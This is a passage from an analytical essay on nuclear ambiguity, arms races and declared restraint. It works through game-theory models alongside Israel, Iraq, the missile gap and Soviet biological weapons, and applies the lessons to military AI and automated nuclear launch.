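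The region's history only partly supports this argument. None of Israel's neighbours has built a nuclear weapon, but Iraq, Libya and Syria all ran secret nuclear programmes. Israel bombed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and another in Syria in 2007, and Libya gave up its programme in 2003. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026 (i24NEWS, *30 House Democrats Demand Transparency on Israel's Nuclear Capabilities Amid Iran War*), partly to keep it from getting a bomb. Critics of a proposed American nuclear agreement with Saudi Arabia object that it would not bar the Saudis from enriching uranium (The Jerusalem Post, *US Senate Republicans, Democrats seek further information on Saudi nuclear deal*). Because Israel has so often used force to impose restraint on the region, it is hard to credit its silence with much of that restraint.

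Ambiguity also has a mixed record as a deterrent. Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in October 1973, and Cohen and Burr note that Israel made no public display of its nuclear capability even in the worst days of that war. More recently, a photograph in The National's *Ageing reactor, six submarines and 50 missiles* (2026) shows a kindergarten in Dimona itself damaged by an Iranian missile. These attacks don't prove openness would have worked better. Egypt and Syria were fighting mainly for territory lost in 1967, and open nuclear powers have suffered limited attacks too, as Britain did in the Falklands in 1982. At most, Israel's bomb has deterred attempts to destroy the country.

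### Cohen's criticisms

Cohen and Burr argue that Israel and the United States should replace the 1969 understanding. They say total secrecy doesn't suit a liberal democracy, whose citizens should be able to hold the government to account for its weapons. It also exposes the United States to charges of double standards when it tells other countries not to build a bomb. And diplomats can't properly discuss a Middle East free of nuclear weapons, or new treaty terms for states outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, while Israel won't acknowledge its weapons. Cohen and Burr contrast this secrecy with the American nuclear deal with India, then under negotiation, which they thought flawed but at least open.

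Thirty Democratic members of Congress made a similar case in a May 2026 letter to Rubio, arguing that Washington could not form a coherent policy on the Iranian and Saudi nuclear programmes while staying silent about Israel's (Office of Joaquin Castro, 2026). Castro, the Texas congressman who led them, told CNN that the United States was fighting alongside Israel without knowing what would lead Israel to use nuclear weapons. Some Israeli strategists also want more disclosure, but for the opposite reason. A commentary from Israel's BESA Center (2026) recommends "selective nuclear disclosure" on the grounds that Israel must make its nuclear deterrent more explicit.

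Castro's objection seems to me the hardest to answer of these.

Uncertainty about when Israel would use nuclear weapons may help deter an enemy, but for an ally it only makes joint war planning harder.

### Saddam Hussein's deterrence by doubt

Iraq had chemical and biological weapons at the start of the 1990s but none by the end of the decade. When Saddam Hussein told his inner circle that the weapons were gone, someone suggested that the regime prove it to the world. According to a 2006 study of the regime by Woods, Lacey and Williamson, he "flatly rejected" the idea because he thought the news would encourage his enemies to attack. Writers on the Iraq war have called this "deterrence by doubt".

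Iraq's ambiguity about its weapons did not deter the United States, which invaded in March 2003. The American government said that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction and might pass them to terrorists. The occupying forces found no stockpiles.

Saddam had more than one enemy to consider, having fought Iran for most of the 1980s. *Strategic ambiguity about military capacity with multiple adversaries*, a game theory paper, models a country facing one adversary that will attack if it is weak and another that will attack pre-emptively if it is growing strong. Ambiguity can be the country's best choice, depending on how aggressive the two adversaries are and how good their intelligence is. If Iran would have attacked a weak Iraq and the United States a strengthening one, Saddam had a reason to stay vague about Iraq's strength, and also a reason to fear that the United States would misjudge it.

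### Baliga and Sjöström's model

Baliga and Sjöström (2008), in *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation*, find that the world would not always be safer if inspectors could make countries like Israel and Iraq reveal what weapons they have, because a country that can keep others in doubt has less need to arm.

Their model has two players. A is a big power with advanced weapons, and B is a small power that starts without them. B can invest in weapons at a cost *k*, and the investment succeeds with probability *s*. B is usually "normal", but with a small probability *t* it is "crazy", meaning it might share its weapons with terrorists. Only B knows which it is, and only A knows *v*, the benefit it would get from attacking B. This benefit is negative if A dislikes war.

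The figures in the following example are invented, but the equations are Baliga and Sjöström's. Let *k* be 0.9, *s* 0.5 and *t* 0.05, and let *v* be equally likely to fall anywhere between −10 and 10. An attack costs B 6, but if B is armed, its weapons win back 5 of that and cost A 10. If A leaves an armed B alone, A suffers a harm of 1 when B is normal and 30 when B is crazy. An attack removes that harm. Leaving out the cost of investing, the payoffs are:

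| | B is armed | B is unarmed |
|---|---|---|
| **A attacks** | A gets *v* − 10, B gets −1 | A gets *v*, B gets −6 |
| **A does not attack** | A gets −1 or −30, a normal B gets 0 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |

A crazy B also gets some benefit from having the weapons in peacetime, which is why it always invests.

The game runs in this order:

1. A learns *v*, and B learns whether it is normal or crazy.
2. A can send B a cheap-talk message.
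3. B decides whether to invest.
4. If B has invested, it learns privately whether it now has weapons.
5. B decides whether to admit inspectors, at a very small cost to itself. They never make mistakes, and they publish what they find.
6. A decides whether to attack.

If *v* is below zero, A is a "dove" and never attacks. The average harm from leaving an armed B alone is 0.05 × 30 + 0.95 × 1 = 2.45, so A will attack even an armed B if *v* − 10 is greater than −2.45, that is, if *v* is above 7.55. Baliga and Sjöström call such an attacker a "hawk". "Opportunists" fall between the two, and attack B if they know it is unarmed but leave it alone if they know it is armed. On these figures, A has a 50 per cent chance of being a dove, about a 38 per cent chance of being an opportunist and about a 12 per cent chance of being a hawk.

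### Why doubt can replace weapons

In what Baliga and Sjöström call the full-disclosure equilibrium, everyone always learns whether B is armed. (In an equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing only their own strategy.) All hawks attack whether or not B is armed, while all opportunists attack only if it is unarmed, so the chance of attack is 12.25 per cent for an armed B and 50 per cent for an unarmed one. Both kinds of B therefore always invest. Half of the investments fail, so B is armed 50 per cent of the time, and A attacks 0.5 × 12.25 + 0.5 × 50 ≈ 31 per cent of the time.

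In the full-ambiguity equilibrium, B never admits inspectors, whether it is armed or not. An unarmed B refuses them to hide its lack of weapons. An armed B refuses because if it unexpectedly revealed its weapons, A would take it for the crazy type, which has the most to gain from avoiding an attack, and would become more likely to attack. Since both refuse, A cannot conclude from a refusal that B is unarmed.

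An opportunist can no longer tell which B it faces, and some opportunists hold back. This protects B even when it has no weapons, so a normal B doesn't always bother to get them. It can't stop investing altogether, though, because A would work this out and lose its fear. The normal type has to be indifferent between investing and not investing, which happens when the expected value of the weapons equals their cost:

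chance of attack × *s* × 5 = *k*

The chance of attack is therefore 0.9 ÷ (0.5 × 5) = 0.36. Given the range of *v*, this means that A attacks when *v* is above 2.8. An attacker at exactly 2.8 must also be indifferent, and that fixes *x*, the probability that the normal type invests:

2.8 = 0.5 × 0.05 × (10 − 30) + 0.5 × 0.95 × *x* × (10 − 1)

The first term on the right covers a crazy B and the second covers a normal B. In each, the bracket is the harm B's weapons would do to A in an attack, minus the peacetime harm that the attack would remove. The equation simplifies to 2.8 = −0.5 + 4.275*x*, so *x* is about 0.77. A normal B invests 77 per cent of the time instead of always, and B is armed 39 per cent of the time instead of 50 per cent.

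If A doesn't know how much the weapons would cost B, B's decision will look random to A even if B simply arms whenever they are cheap enough.

### Why doubt also brings mistaken attacks

A attacks 36 per cent of the time under ambiguity, compared with 31 per cent under full disclosure. Opportunists with *v* between 2.8 and 7.55 now attack without knowing whether B is armed, and 9.3 per cent of the time they hit an armed B that they would have left alone under full disclosure. Opportunists with *v* between 0 and 2.8 hold back, and 8.5 per cent of the time this spares an unarmed B that they would otherwise have attacked. These mistakes nearly cancel out, so most of the rise in attacks comes from B being unarmed more often, which makes it a more tempting target.

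A normal B still prefers ambiguity. If it does not invest, it faces a 36 per cent chance of losing 6, an expected loss of 2.16. Under full disclosure it spends 0.9 on weapons and still expects to lose 1.56 to attacks, for a total of 2.46. Hawks and doves also prefer ambiguity, since they have already decided what to do and would rather B had no weapons. The opportunists in the middle, with *v* between about 0.2 and 5.4, are worse off under ambiguity. They make up roughly a quarter of all possible attackers and would accept a better-armed B in return for knowing what it has.

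### When a message brings in the inspectors

This disagreement among the types of A makes a third outcome possible, the mixed-inspections equilibrium. A sends either a tough message, which amounts to a demand for inspections, or a conciliatory one. Only the middle opportunists send the tough message. B then invests, and admits the inspectors if it has weapons. Doves and hawks both send the conciliatory message because they want B to stay unarmed, though the hawks' motive is worse. After a conciliatory message, B refuses inspections and its normal type invests only some of the time.

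With the same figures, A sends the tough message when *v* lies between 0.34 and 4.19, which happens about 19 per cent of the time. The normal type of B always invests after a tough message and invests 65 per cent of the time after a conciliatory one.

| | Full disclosure | Full ambiguity | Mixed inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal B invests | 100% | 77% | 71% |
| B ends up armed | 50% | 39% | 36% |
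| A attacks | 31% | 36% | 39% |
| Normal B's expected loss, ignoring inspection costs | 2.46 | 2.16 | 2.49 |

Every type of A does at least as well with mixed inspections as with full disclosure, because it can always send the tough message and get the same result. B does slightly worse in this example. The equilibrium also fails if hawks are too common relative to doves, because B will suspect that a friendly message comes from a hawk and will arm regardless of the message.

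Hawks and doves send the same message here. Baliga later complained that aggressive and peaceable governments would do the same. A's words are still informative because opportunists want something different and, to get it, will accept a higher chance that B is armed.

### How far the model fits Iraq and Israel

In the example, A would rather attack an unarmed B than an armed one, unless it became much surer that B was crazy. But the American government justified invading Iraq by saying that Iraq was armed. Baliga and Sjöström briefly consider an attacker that reasons this way, which they call a "tough dove", but leave it out of their main model. A tough dove would not attack an unarmed B, but it would attack an armed one because B might be crazy. If the United States was a tough dove in 2003, leaving doubt about his weapons was the worst policy Saddam could have chosen, and proving that he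 had none was his best hope.

It is less clear whether proof that he had no weapons would have saved Saddam Hussein. United Nations inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 and had found no stockpiles when the invasion began four months later. The United States may have been a hawk that would have invaded whatever the inspectors reported, or a tough dove that no longer believed inspectors could catch a regime with a long record of deceiving them. The model excludes the second possibility because it assumes that A always believes the inspectors.

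Israel fits Baliga and Sjöström's model less well, even though they mention it as an example of ambiguity. In the model, the small power benefits because the big power doesn't know whether it is armed. Israel did arm, and its most important protector probably knew. Cohen and Burr think it likely that Meir acknowledged the weapons to Nixon, openly or tacitly, when they met privately. Israel still had to pay for a bomb, but opacity spared it and the United States the consequences of admitting that it had one.

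### What changes between major powers with AI

The model's case for ambiguity depends on weapons being expensive enough that a state would rather not buy them. In the example, ambiguity reduces arming only if the investment costs between about 0.78 and 1.0. Above that range, by Baliga and Sjöström's condition, a normal B would not arm even in full view. Below it, a normal B always invests, whether or not A can see. At a cost of 0.5, for instance, B is armed 50 per cent of the time and A attacks 31 per cent of the time, the same rates as under full disclosure. Under ambiguity, however, about three in ten of those attacks hit an armed B that A would have left alone if it had known.

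The cost of military AI probably falls below the range for a major power. The United States and China already pay for chips, models and engineers for commercial reasons, and a military version can add little to that cost. They also want these systems for intelligence, logistics and planning, whereas a normal B in the model benefits from its weapons only if it is attacked. Neither country is therefore likely to forgo military AI just because its rival already suspects it has some.

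Baliga and Sjöström also let only B choose whether to arm. A can attack or hold back, but it can't respond to its doubts by building more weapons of its own, which is what a nervous major power is most likely to do. The rival in the earlier hedging example armed whenever it put the chance of facing the drones above 4 per cent. Ambiguity in the model lowers the chance that B is armed from 50 to 39 per cent, so that rival would arm either way.

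An earlier paper by the same economists, *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström 2004), comes closer to this situation. In its model, two countries decide at the same time whether to acquire new weapons. Nearly always, each would most like neither to get them, but each wants the weapons if it thinks the other will get them. There is a small chance that either country would arm regardless, and under some conditions this is enough to make an arms race certain, because each side is unsure about the other and arms out of fear. If countries that would arm regardless are rare enough, non-binding talks beforehand can make an arms race unlikely.

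The option to attack also matters less. An unarmed B is in danger because opportunists can attack it at little risk. The United States, China and Russia already deter invasion with nuclear weapons, so doubt about their AI adds little protection against it. Such doubt might still deter smaller provocations, such as the seizure of an island or a cyberattack, but Israel's undeclared bomb has failed to prevent attacks of this kind.

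Assuming perfect inspectors was already generous at Dimona, where they were looking for a factory. With software, an unarmed state can't easily prove that it has no weapons, and an armed state has good reason to hide the ones it has. In the full-disclosure equilibrium, A can read B's refusal as a sign of weakness, since an armed B would have shown its weapons. A rival could infer very little from a refusal over AI. Full disclosure may therefore not be possible, in which case the alternative to ambiguity would be a declaration that the rival can only partly check.

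In the model, B also invests only once and either gets a weapon or doesn't, and the weapon never changes afterwards, so whatever inspectors find is still true when A makes its decision. AI systems improve in steps, so inspectors' findings may be out of date within months. Baliga and Sjöström acknowledge that real weapons programmes have several stages and that a state partway through may be especially vulnerable to a pre-emptive attack, but they leave this problem for later work. If a rival thinks a state is close to a decisive advance in AI, vagueness about its progress could put that state in more danger than vagueness about a finished weapon would.

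The model applies better to a small state with a much stronger neighbour, if buying autonomous drones would strain the small state's budget and the neighbour cannot tell whether it has them. Even then, the small state would need to worry about facing a tough dove. Israel managed the equivalent danger by confiding in the one government that could have punished it and telling everyone else nothing. The United States and China would find that hard to copy, because each most needs to reassure the government it most wants to keep guessing.

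## Soviet missile claims and the American renunciation of biological weapons

Doubt about Saddam Hussein's weapons ended in an invasion. A rival that cannot safely invade is more likely to respond to doubt by building weapons of its own, which is what supporters of declared restraint fear most. Between 1957 and 1961 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted of intercontinental missiles that he mostly did not have, and the United States built its own in large numbers. In November 1969 President Richard Nixon publicly gave up biological weapons, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its own programme. Much of the arming in both cases had domestic causes, so they are weak evidence that uncertainty causes arms races or that reassurance doesn't stop them.

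### Khrushchev's missiles

On 26 August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that could carry a warhead to the United States. On 4 October it used the same type of rocket to launch Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. In February 1959 Khrushchev claimed that his country had "organized the mass production of intercontinental ballistic missiles". CIA analysts accepted this as fact in a paper that June, according to Bird and Bird in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a collection of histories and documents published by the agency.

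Western governments had little evidence with which to check Soviet missile claims. Foreigners could not visit most of the Soviet Union, and for most of the 1950s Western intelligence had no agents with access to the missile programme. American U-2 spy planes had photographed the test ranges but not most of the places where missiles might be deployed.

The missile was in fact a poor weapon. It used supercooled fuel that could not stay in the tanks for long, and it needed enormous launch facilities. The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970) concludes that some time in 1958 the Soviets decided to deploy only a few and wait for better designs. American intelligence agencies did not know this. In December 1957 they had forecast that the Soviets could have 500 ICBMs by some point between mid-1960 and mid-1961. By February 1960 they had lowered the forecast and begun counting launchers, but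 they were still far too high:

| Soviet launchers | Mid-1960 | Mid-1961 | Mid-1962 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed forecast, February 1960 | 35 | 140–200 | 250–350 | 350–450 |
| Air Force dissent | 35 | 185 | 385 | 640 |
| Actual number | 4 | 4 | 38 | 91 |

### Why the forecasts were too high

In a chapter that Bird and Bird reprint, the journalist Fred Kaplan traces the figure of 500 to an earlier mistake about bombers. At a Moscow air show in July 1955, American attachés counted 28 of the new Bison bombers. Air Force analysts assumed that the Soviets had about twice as many, and by 1956 the agencies were forecasting 500 long-range bombers. CIA economists then studied the tail numbers and found that the factory was making Bisons in batches of five, not the ten that the forecast assumed. After Sputnik the agencies dropped the bomber forecast but applied the same 500 to missiles.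 They still believed that the Soviets wanted enough weapons to destroy America's nuclear forces, which they thought would take roughly 500.

By August 1958 the CIA had detected only six Soviet ICBM tests. Thomas Lanphier, who worked for the company that made America's Atlas missile, told Senator Stuart Symington that the real number was much higher. In his company's experience a missile needed at least twenty tests before it was ready, so six tests were unlikely to produce the 100 working missiles forecast for 1960. Over the next few months the CIA's director, Allen Dulles, came to believe instead that the forecast was wrong, but his staff had no better one.

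When analysts found no missiles, they did not treat this as proof that there were none, because large areas of the Soviet Union remained unphotographed. Intelligence officers at Strategic Air Command, which ran America's bombers and land-based missiles, went further. They claimed that the Soviets were hiding ICBMs in barn silos and medieval monasteries, a form of worst-case planning in which a failure to find missiles only suggests that they are better hidden.

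Outside analysts' assumptions were sometimes less cautious than they thought. Strategists at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked mainly for the Air Force, tested their conclusions by assuming a Soviet attack with only 150 or 250 missiles. They did not know that some intelligence agencies expected as few as 50.

The armed services interpreted the same evidence in ways that suited their budgets. In August 1960 the Air Force forecast 700 Soviet ICBMs by mid-1963, the CIA 400, and the Army and Navy 200. The Air Force wanted thousands of ICBMs, and a large Soviet force would justify them. The Army and Navy were competing with it for money and had reason to keep the figure low, yet even their forecast was more than twice the true number. For mid-1961 they expected about 50 launchers, but there were four. Ignorance alone could therefore produce a large overestimate. It may also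 explain the CIA's 400, since the CIA had no missiles to buy, but it explains the Air Force's extra 300 less convincingly.

### What the satellites showed

On 1 May 1960 the Soviets shot down a U-2 that was on its way to photograph suspected missile sites, including Plesetsk in northern Russia, where they had in fact been building launchers. The shootdown ended U-2 flights over Soviet territory. In August the first successful Corona spy satellite brought back usable photographs of more of the country than all 24 U-2 missions combined. One Corona mission was not enough, because analysts needed to show that almost all of the country had no missiles.

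In the spring of 1961 Colonel Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet officer spying for the Americans and the British, reported that Khrushchev was bluffing. More satellite photographs that summer showed that suspected sites were either not missile bases or still in an early stage of construction. In September the agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, which was still too high.

President Eisenhower had doubted the missile gap for years, partly because he had asked an aide to find out what had become of the bomber gap. But the U-2 was secret, so he could not tell Symington or other critics in Congress why he was confident. Belief in the missile gap therefore persisted because of American secrecy as well as Soviet secrecy.

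### How much of the build-up was fear

After Sputnik, the American government started or accelerated about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at once. RealClearHistory's *Blame Bad Numbers for ICBM Scare* (2021) also says the missile gap influenced the very close 1960 presidential election, which John Kennedy won after criticising Eisenhower's defence policy.

The timing of Kennedy's missile buildup is the best evidence of his reasons for it. According to Military Wiki, his defense secretary, Robert McNamara, examined satellite photographs in January 1961 and saw no launchers, and in February he said that there was no evidence of a large Soviet effort to build ICBMs. In March Kennedy nevertheless asked Congress for more missile submarines and more capacity to produce the Minuteman ICBM. By 1967 the United States had 1,054 ICBMs and 656 missiles on submarines, and it had built most of them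 after the September 1961 estimate showed that there was no missile gap. An estimate published by the U.S. State Department put the Soviet ICBM force at 205 to 235 launchers in mid-1964, when the American force was already several hundred missiles larger.

In a 1967 speech, McNamara said that better information about Soviet plans would have let the United States manage with a smaller arsenal. This is a reasonable defence, because satellites could show what the Soviets had built but not what they would build next. Penkovsky himself had warned that they would eventually have many missiles. But McNamara also had a political reason for wanting a larger arsenal. The journalist David Halberstam reports that Kennedy asked him why he wanted 950 missiles when White House advisers thought 450 would do. McNamara replied that 950 was the smallest number he could take to Congress without getting murdered.

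If Halberstam's account is right, roughly half of that programme was included to get it through Congress. Uncertainty explains the rush after Sputnik much better than it explains the eventual size of the force.

Khrushchev's bluff gained him little. It didn't make the Western powers accept his terms over Berlin, and American intelligence exposed it in 1961, at the height of a second Berlin crisis. By then the missile gap favoured the United States, and historians often give this as one of his reasons for sending shorter-range missiles to Cuba in 1962. The Soviet Union then built ICBMs in large numbers and had more than the United States by 1970.

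### Nixon gives up biological weapons

The United States had been developing biological weapons since the Second World War, mainly at Fort Detrick in Maryland. On 25 November 1969 Nixon announced that it would end the program, destroy its stocks and keep only defensive research. No treaty required this, which makes it a clear example of declared restraint.

*Biological warfare*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology, rejects two popular explanations for Nixon's decision to renounce biological weapons. One is that he feared a global plague, but the agents in the American arsenal did not spread from person to person. The other is a 1968 accident in Utah that killed 3,000 sheep, but the cause was nerve gas, a chemical weapon. The reviewer finds it more plausible that American planners worried about poorer countries acquiring biological weapons as a "poor man's atomic bomb". The weapons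 were cheap, and secret field trials had shown that they could kill on a huge scale. A rich country with nuclear weapons had little to gain by proving to other countries that biological weapons worked.

The American military also lost little by giving up biological weapons. They act slowly and depend on the weather, which makes them hard to use in battle, and the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter a biological attack. Nixon had not given up tear gas and herbicides, and he wanted to calm criticism of their use by American forces in Vietnam.

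The government acted on the pledge between 1971 and 1973 by destroying its stocks, mostly at an arsenal in Arkansas, and turning over part of Fort Detrick to cancer research. Outsiders could see these changes, which would take time to reverse. But a suspicious observer still knew only about the weapons and laboratories that the Americans had disclosed, and defensive research needs many of the same germs and much of the same equipment as a weapons programme.

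The renunciation also revived a British proposal for a treaty on biological weapons alone. Moscow had insisted on covering chemical weapons in the same treaty but dropped this demand in 1971. According to CISSM, a security research centre at the University of Maryland, the text the Americans and Soviets then agreed on omitted two important provisions of the British draft, on-site verification and a ban on research. Governments signed the Biological Weapons Convention on 10 April 1972, and it came into force in March 1975. It made Nixon's renunciation binding but gave nobody the right to inspect Soviet laboratories.

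### The Soviet Union does the opposite

The Soviet biological weapons programme dated from about 1928 and had always been awkward to discuss. In February 1938 Marshal Kliment Voroshilov publicly promised that the Soviet Union would keep to the agreement against using poison gas and germs, but added that if its enemies broke it, "we are prepared—fully prepared—to use them also". Zilinskas (2016) writes in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* that the Kremlin considered this a gross indiscretion. Voroshilov had in effect admitted to having such weapons, when the official Soviet line was that only capitalist states had them.

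According to CISSM, the Soviet Union decided at the end of 1971 to expand the programme massively, months before it signed the convention. Soviet scientists set out to use genetic engineering to create bacteria and viruses better suited to war than anything in nature. A plan codenamed Ferment covered weapons against people, and another called Ekology covered weapons against animals and crops. A civilian organisation called Biopreparat did much of the work. The programme continued after the convention took effect in 1975 and made it illegal.

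Some Soviet diplomats knew they were defending a lie. In May 1990 the American and British governments formally accused Moscow of violating the convention. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who later moved to the United States, took the draft reply to Viktor Karpov, a deputy foreign minister. Karpov told him, "I know that none of what is written here is true" (CISSM (2019)). Boris Yeltsin, the first president of post-Soviet Russia, admitted the violation in 1992 and ordered the work to stop.

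### Did Moscow disbelieve the pledge?

If Soviet leaders thought that Nixon was lying, they had a defensive reason to expand their biological weapons programme. There is some evidence that they believed this, and that American intelligence was partly to blame. According to the Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012), the historians Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas found that American operatives had spread false stories of a secret American programme that continued after 1969. They conclude that, at a minimum, Soviet officials seem to have increased production of an anthrax weapon because they wrongly believed the Americans were doing the same.

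One channel for the disinformation was Dmitri Polyakov, a Soviet military intelligence general secretly working for the Americans. Raymond Garthoff, a historian and former American diplomat, has described how Polyakov passed it to Moscow. Soviet leaders intensified their biological weapons work in January 1973, at about the time the disinformation arrived.

If the deception led to the 1973 decision to produce more anthrax, American intelligence officers undermined Nixon's pledge of restraint by trying to make the Soviets waste money on an arms race that the United States had left. But that decision came more than a year after the one that launched the big expansion, so the deception is a better explanation for the extra anthrax than for the programme itself.

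Zilinskas points to other causes, especially the ambitions of Soviet biologists. Their field had fallen far behind the West, where scientists were developing genetic engineering. They could persuade the state to pay for the new techniques by "playing the military card". Like the American Air Force, they stood to benefit professionally from a threat.

The Soviets may have believed the American pledge to renounce biological weapons and found cheating more attractive as a result. Once the United States had destroyed its biological weapons, the Soviet Union could be the only superpower to have them.

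The evidence can't settle the matter. The Soviet documents remain classified, and most of what historians know comes from Biopreparat employees, who lacked the clearance to learn how leaders had made their decisions. Still, the programme was already more than forty years old and scientists were lobbying to modernise it, so it would probably have continued without American deception.

### What the United States got out of it

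The pledge failed to restrain the Soviet Union, but it may have served American interests anyway. The United States gave up weapons it did not much want, and it could still answer a biological attack with nuclear or conventional forces. Keeping its own stocks would have done little to protect Americans from Soviet anthrax. The United States also gained a treaty stigmatising cheap weapons that weaker countries might have used against it, and it could cite that treaty when it confronted Moscow in 1990.

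The Soviet programme still left a real danger. Its scientists developed anthrax that resisted several drugs, and Leitenberg and Zilinskas think such strains probably remain in the freezers of Russian military laboratories. A treaty with inspections might have prevented this, if the Soviets had been willing to sign it. An American arsenal of the same weapons would not have prevented it. The Soviet violation is therefore an argument for verification, but only a weak one for keeping quiet about American plans.

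### The arms-race game

A single decision to arm can come from fear of the other side, from hope of an advantage over it, or from pressure at home. Baliga and Sjöström (2011), in *The Hobbesian Trap*, separate the first two in a simple version of the arms-race game they published in 2004. Two countries decide at the same time whether to arm. Arming costs a country *c*, and only that country knows its own *c*. A country that arms alone gains an advantage, which represents greed, and a country that alone stays unarmed suffers a loss, which represents fear. If the advantage is 0.5 and the loss is 11 (the figures here are invented), a country's payoffs are:

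| | Rival arms | Rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **Country arms** | −*c* | 0.5 − *c* |
| **Country holds back** | −11 | 0 |

A country with a cost below 0.5 arms whatever its rival does. If its cost is between 0.5 and 11, it prefers to match its rival. If its cost is above 11, it never arms.

If each country's cost is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 10, only 5 per cent of countries would arm regardless of what their rival did. In equilibrium, however, all countries would arm, including the 95 per cent that would hold back if they were sure their rival would too.

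To see why, let *p* be a country's estimate of the chance that its rival will arm. It expects to get 0.5 × (1 − *p*) − *c* if it arms and −11 × *p* if it doesn't, so it arms when

*c* < 0.5 + 10.5 × *p*.

Each country knows that *p*, the probability that its rival arms, is at least 5 per cent, because 5 per cent of rivals arm regardless. It therefore arms if its cost of arming is below 1.025, as it is for 10.25 per cent of countries. The rival can work this out too, so *p* must be at least 10.25 per cent, which leads the nearly 16 per cent of countries with a cost below about 1.58 to arm. By the fifteenth round of this reasoning, every country arms.

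If the loss from being caught unarmed were 6 instead of 11, countries with arming costs above 6 would never arm. The others could count on that and would have less reason to arm themselves, so only about 11 per cent of countries would arm in equilibrium.

In the earlier hedging example, a state bought drones once it put the chance of facing them above 4 per cent, but the rival's behaviour was fixed. In this case each side also worries about what the other thinks of it, so a small doubt grows.

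With the original figures, the chance that neither country arms is zero without talks, and non-binding talks can raise it to roughly two in five. Countries whose costs of arming are high or very low send a friendly message, while those in between send a hostile one. If two countries send hostile messages, neither arms, because each has shown that it mainly wants to match the other. The danger is that the most aggressive countries pose as peaceful and arm after promising not to. Baliga and Sjöström call this an "insincere dovish strategy" and give the example of Hitler, who signed a naval agreement with Britain in 1935 without intending to respect it. The Soviet signature on the Biological Weapons Convention fits the description too.

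The game also shows why fear and domestic politics are hard to separate in the missile gap. In an extension of Baliga and Sjöström's model, citizens judge their leader by whether they would have made the same choice, so frightened voters replace a leader who holds back against an armed rival. Symington's attacks on Eisenhower worked because voters were uncertain about Soviet missiles, so even a well-informed president could have had political reasons to build.

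In 1969 the United States probably would not have built biological weapons even if it had known that the Soviets were building them. Such a country can safely renounce a weapon even if its rival does not believe it. If the Soviet programme was driven by its own scientists, the Soviet Union was closer to a country that arms whatever its rival does, and different wording in Nixon's pledge would not have changed that.

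### When doubt makes a rival hold back

In the game above, one side's arming makes the other want to arm more, so economists would call their choices strategic complements. Choices are strategic substitutes when one side's arming makes the other hold back, as in the game of chicken, where the worst result comes when neither driver swerves.

Suppose that arming alone now brings an advantage of 6, that being the only unarmed country costs 2, and that arming costs 4:

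| | Rival arms | Rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **Country arms** | −4 | 2 |
| **Country holds back** | −2 | 0 |

This country wants to arm only if its rival won't, so it arms only if it puts the chance of the rival arming below 50 per cent. A rival may therefore restrain it by keeping it in doubt. Doubt may also restrain the opportunists in the model of hidden arsenals, who attack only if they think their target is probably unarmed.

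Whether doubt about a rival encourages arming depends on which is larger, the advantage of being ahead or the loss from being behind. If the loss is larger, doubt encourages arming, and declared restraint can help when the rival believes it. If the advantage is larger, doubt discourages arming, and declared restraint that the rival believes may tempt it to take the lead. On the darker reading of Soviet conduct after 1969, the American renunciation tempted the Soviets in this way.

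### Which game is military AI?

Most military AI is probably a strategic complement for the United States and China. Each has the money and engineers to respond to the other, and falling badly behind in defending networks or detecting attacks could be very damaging. Such a rival is unlikely to give up just because it suspects it is behind, since the Soviet Union didn't give up in the 1960s when it really was behind.

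A small state may not try to compete if it thinks that a much richer neighbour's drones will always outmatch its own. It may spend its money on something else or rely on an ally, and the neighbour then gains by seeming stronger than it is. Some AI capability could also be so decisive that whoever gets it first keeps the whole advantage, but even then a close competitor would have reason to race until it was sure that it had lost.

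The severity of the race depends on what AI can do to nuclear forces. As long as both countries can retaliate with nuclear weapons, either can survive being behind in AI, so it loses fairly little by holding back. If AI could find hidden submarines or disable nuclear command and control, a country that held back would lose much more, and even a slight doubt might start the chain of reasoning that leads everyone to arm.

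Governments that can get military AI cheaply from commercial work, however, would adopt it for many uses even if they were certain that their rivals would not. Ambiguity and reassurance therefore matter less for those uses than either side of the argument supposes. The United States kept building missiles after 1961 despite having better information about Soviet missiles, which suggests that reassurance may not stop a programme.

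Some military uses of AI are also risky for the country that adopts them, because they might cause an accidental war or take a decision out of its leaders' hands. A government may not want these uses even if its rival has them, much as Nixon did not want biological weapons, and it can renounce them without first having to trust anyone. Letting a computer launch nuclear weapons may be one such use.

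## Automated nuclear launch as a threat and as something to renounce

The United States, Britain, France and China have all said that humans will keep control over the use of their nuclear weapons. This promise seems to give up little, since few leaders would want a computer to start a nuclear war for them. But the theory of deterrence that supporters of ambiguity rely on also provides an argument for building such a computer.

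### Why a leader might give up the choice

A nuclear threat is hard to believe when the other side has nuclear weapons too. Suppose Russia seized part of Estonia and threatened a nuclear strike on anyone who intervened. NATO governments might reason that a strike would bring retaliation on Russia, and that no Russian leader would accept that to keep a piece of Estonia.

Thomas Schelling's solution was to threaten a risk of disaster instead of disaster itself. He imagined two mountain climbers roped together. One can't credibly threaten to jump, because both would die, but he can move closer to the edge, where either might slip, until the other gives way. Governments have tried to do the same by putting missiles on high alert or by staking their leaders' reputations on public threats, which is how Sagan's commitment trap arises. Some have let junior officers launch on their own authority,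 as American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan did in various circumstances. All of these measures still require a person to decide to fire.

Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) argue in *Out of the Loop* that software could remove most of what is left of that choice. A computer doesn't take into account that a nuclear strike would be ruinous unless somebody programs it to. A leader who switches on an automatic launch system is like a driver in a game of chicken who throws the steering wheel out of the car, so that the other driver can see that only one of them can still swerve.

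In the earlier island example, the invader went ahead for a prize worth 30 when it put the chance of punishment at 10 per cent, but held back when it put the chance at 90 per cent. A leader who automates nuclear launch hopes to raise the adversary's estimate of that chance in the same way.

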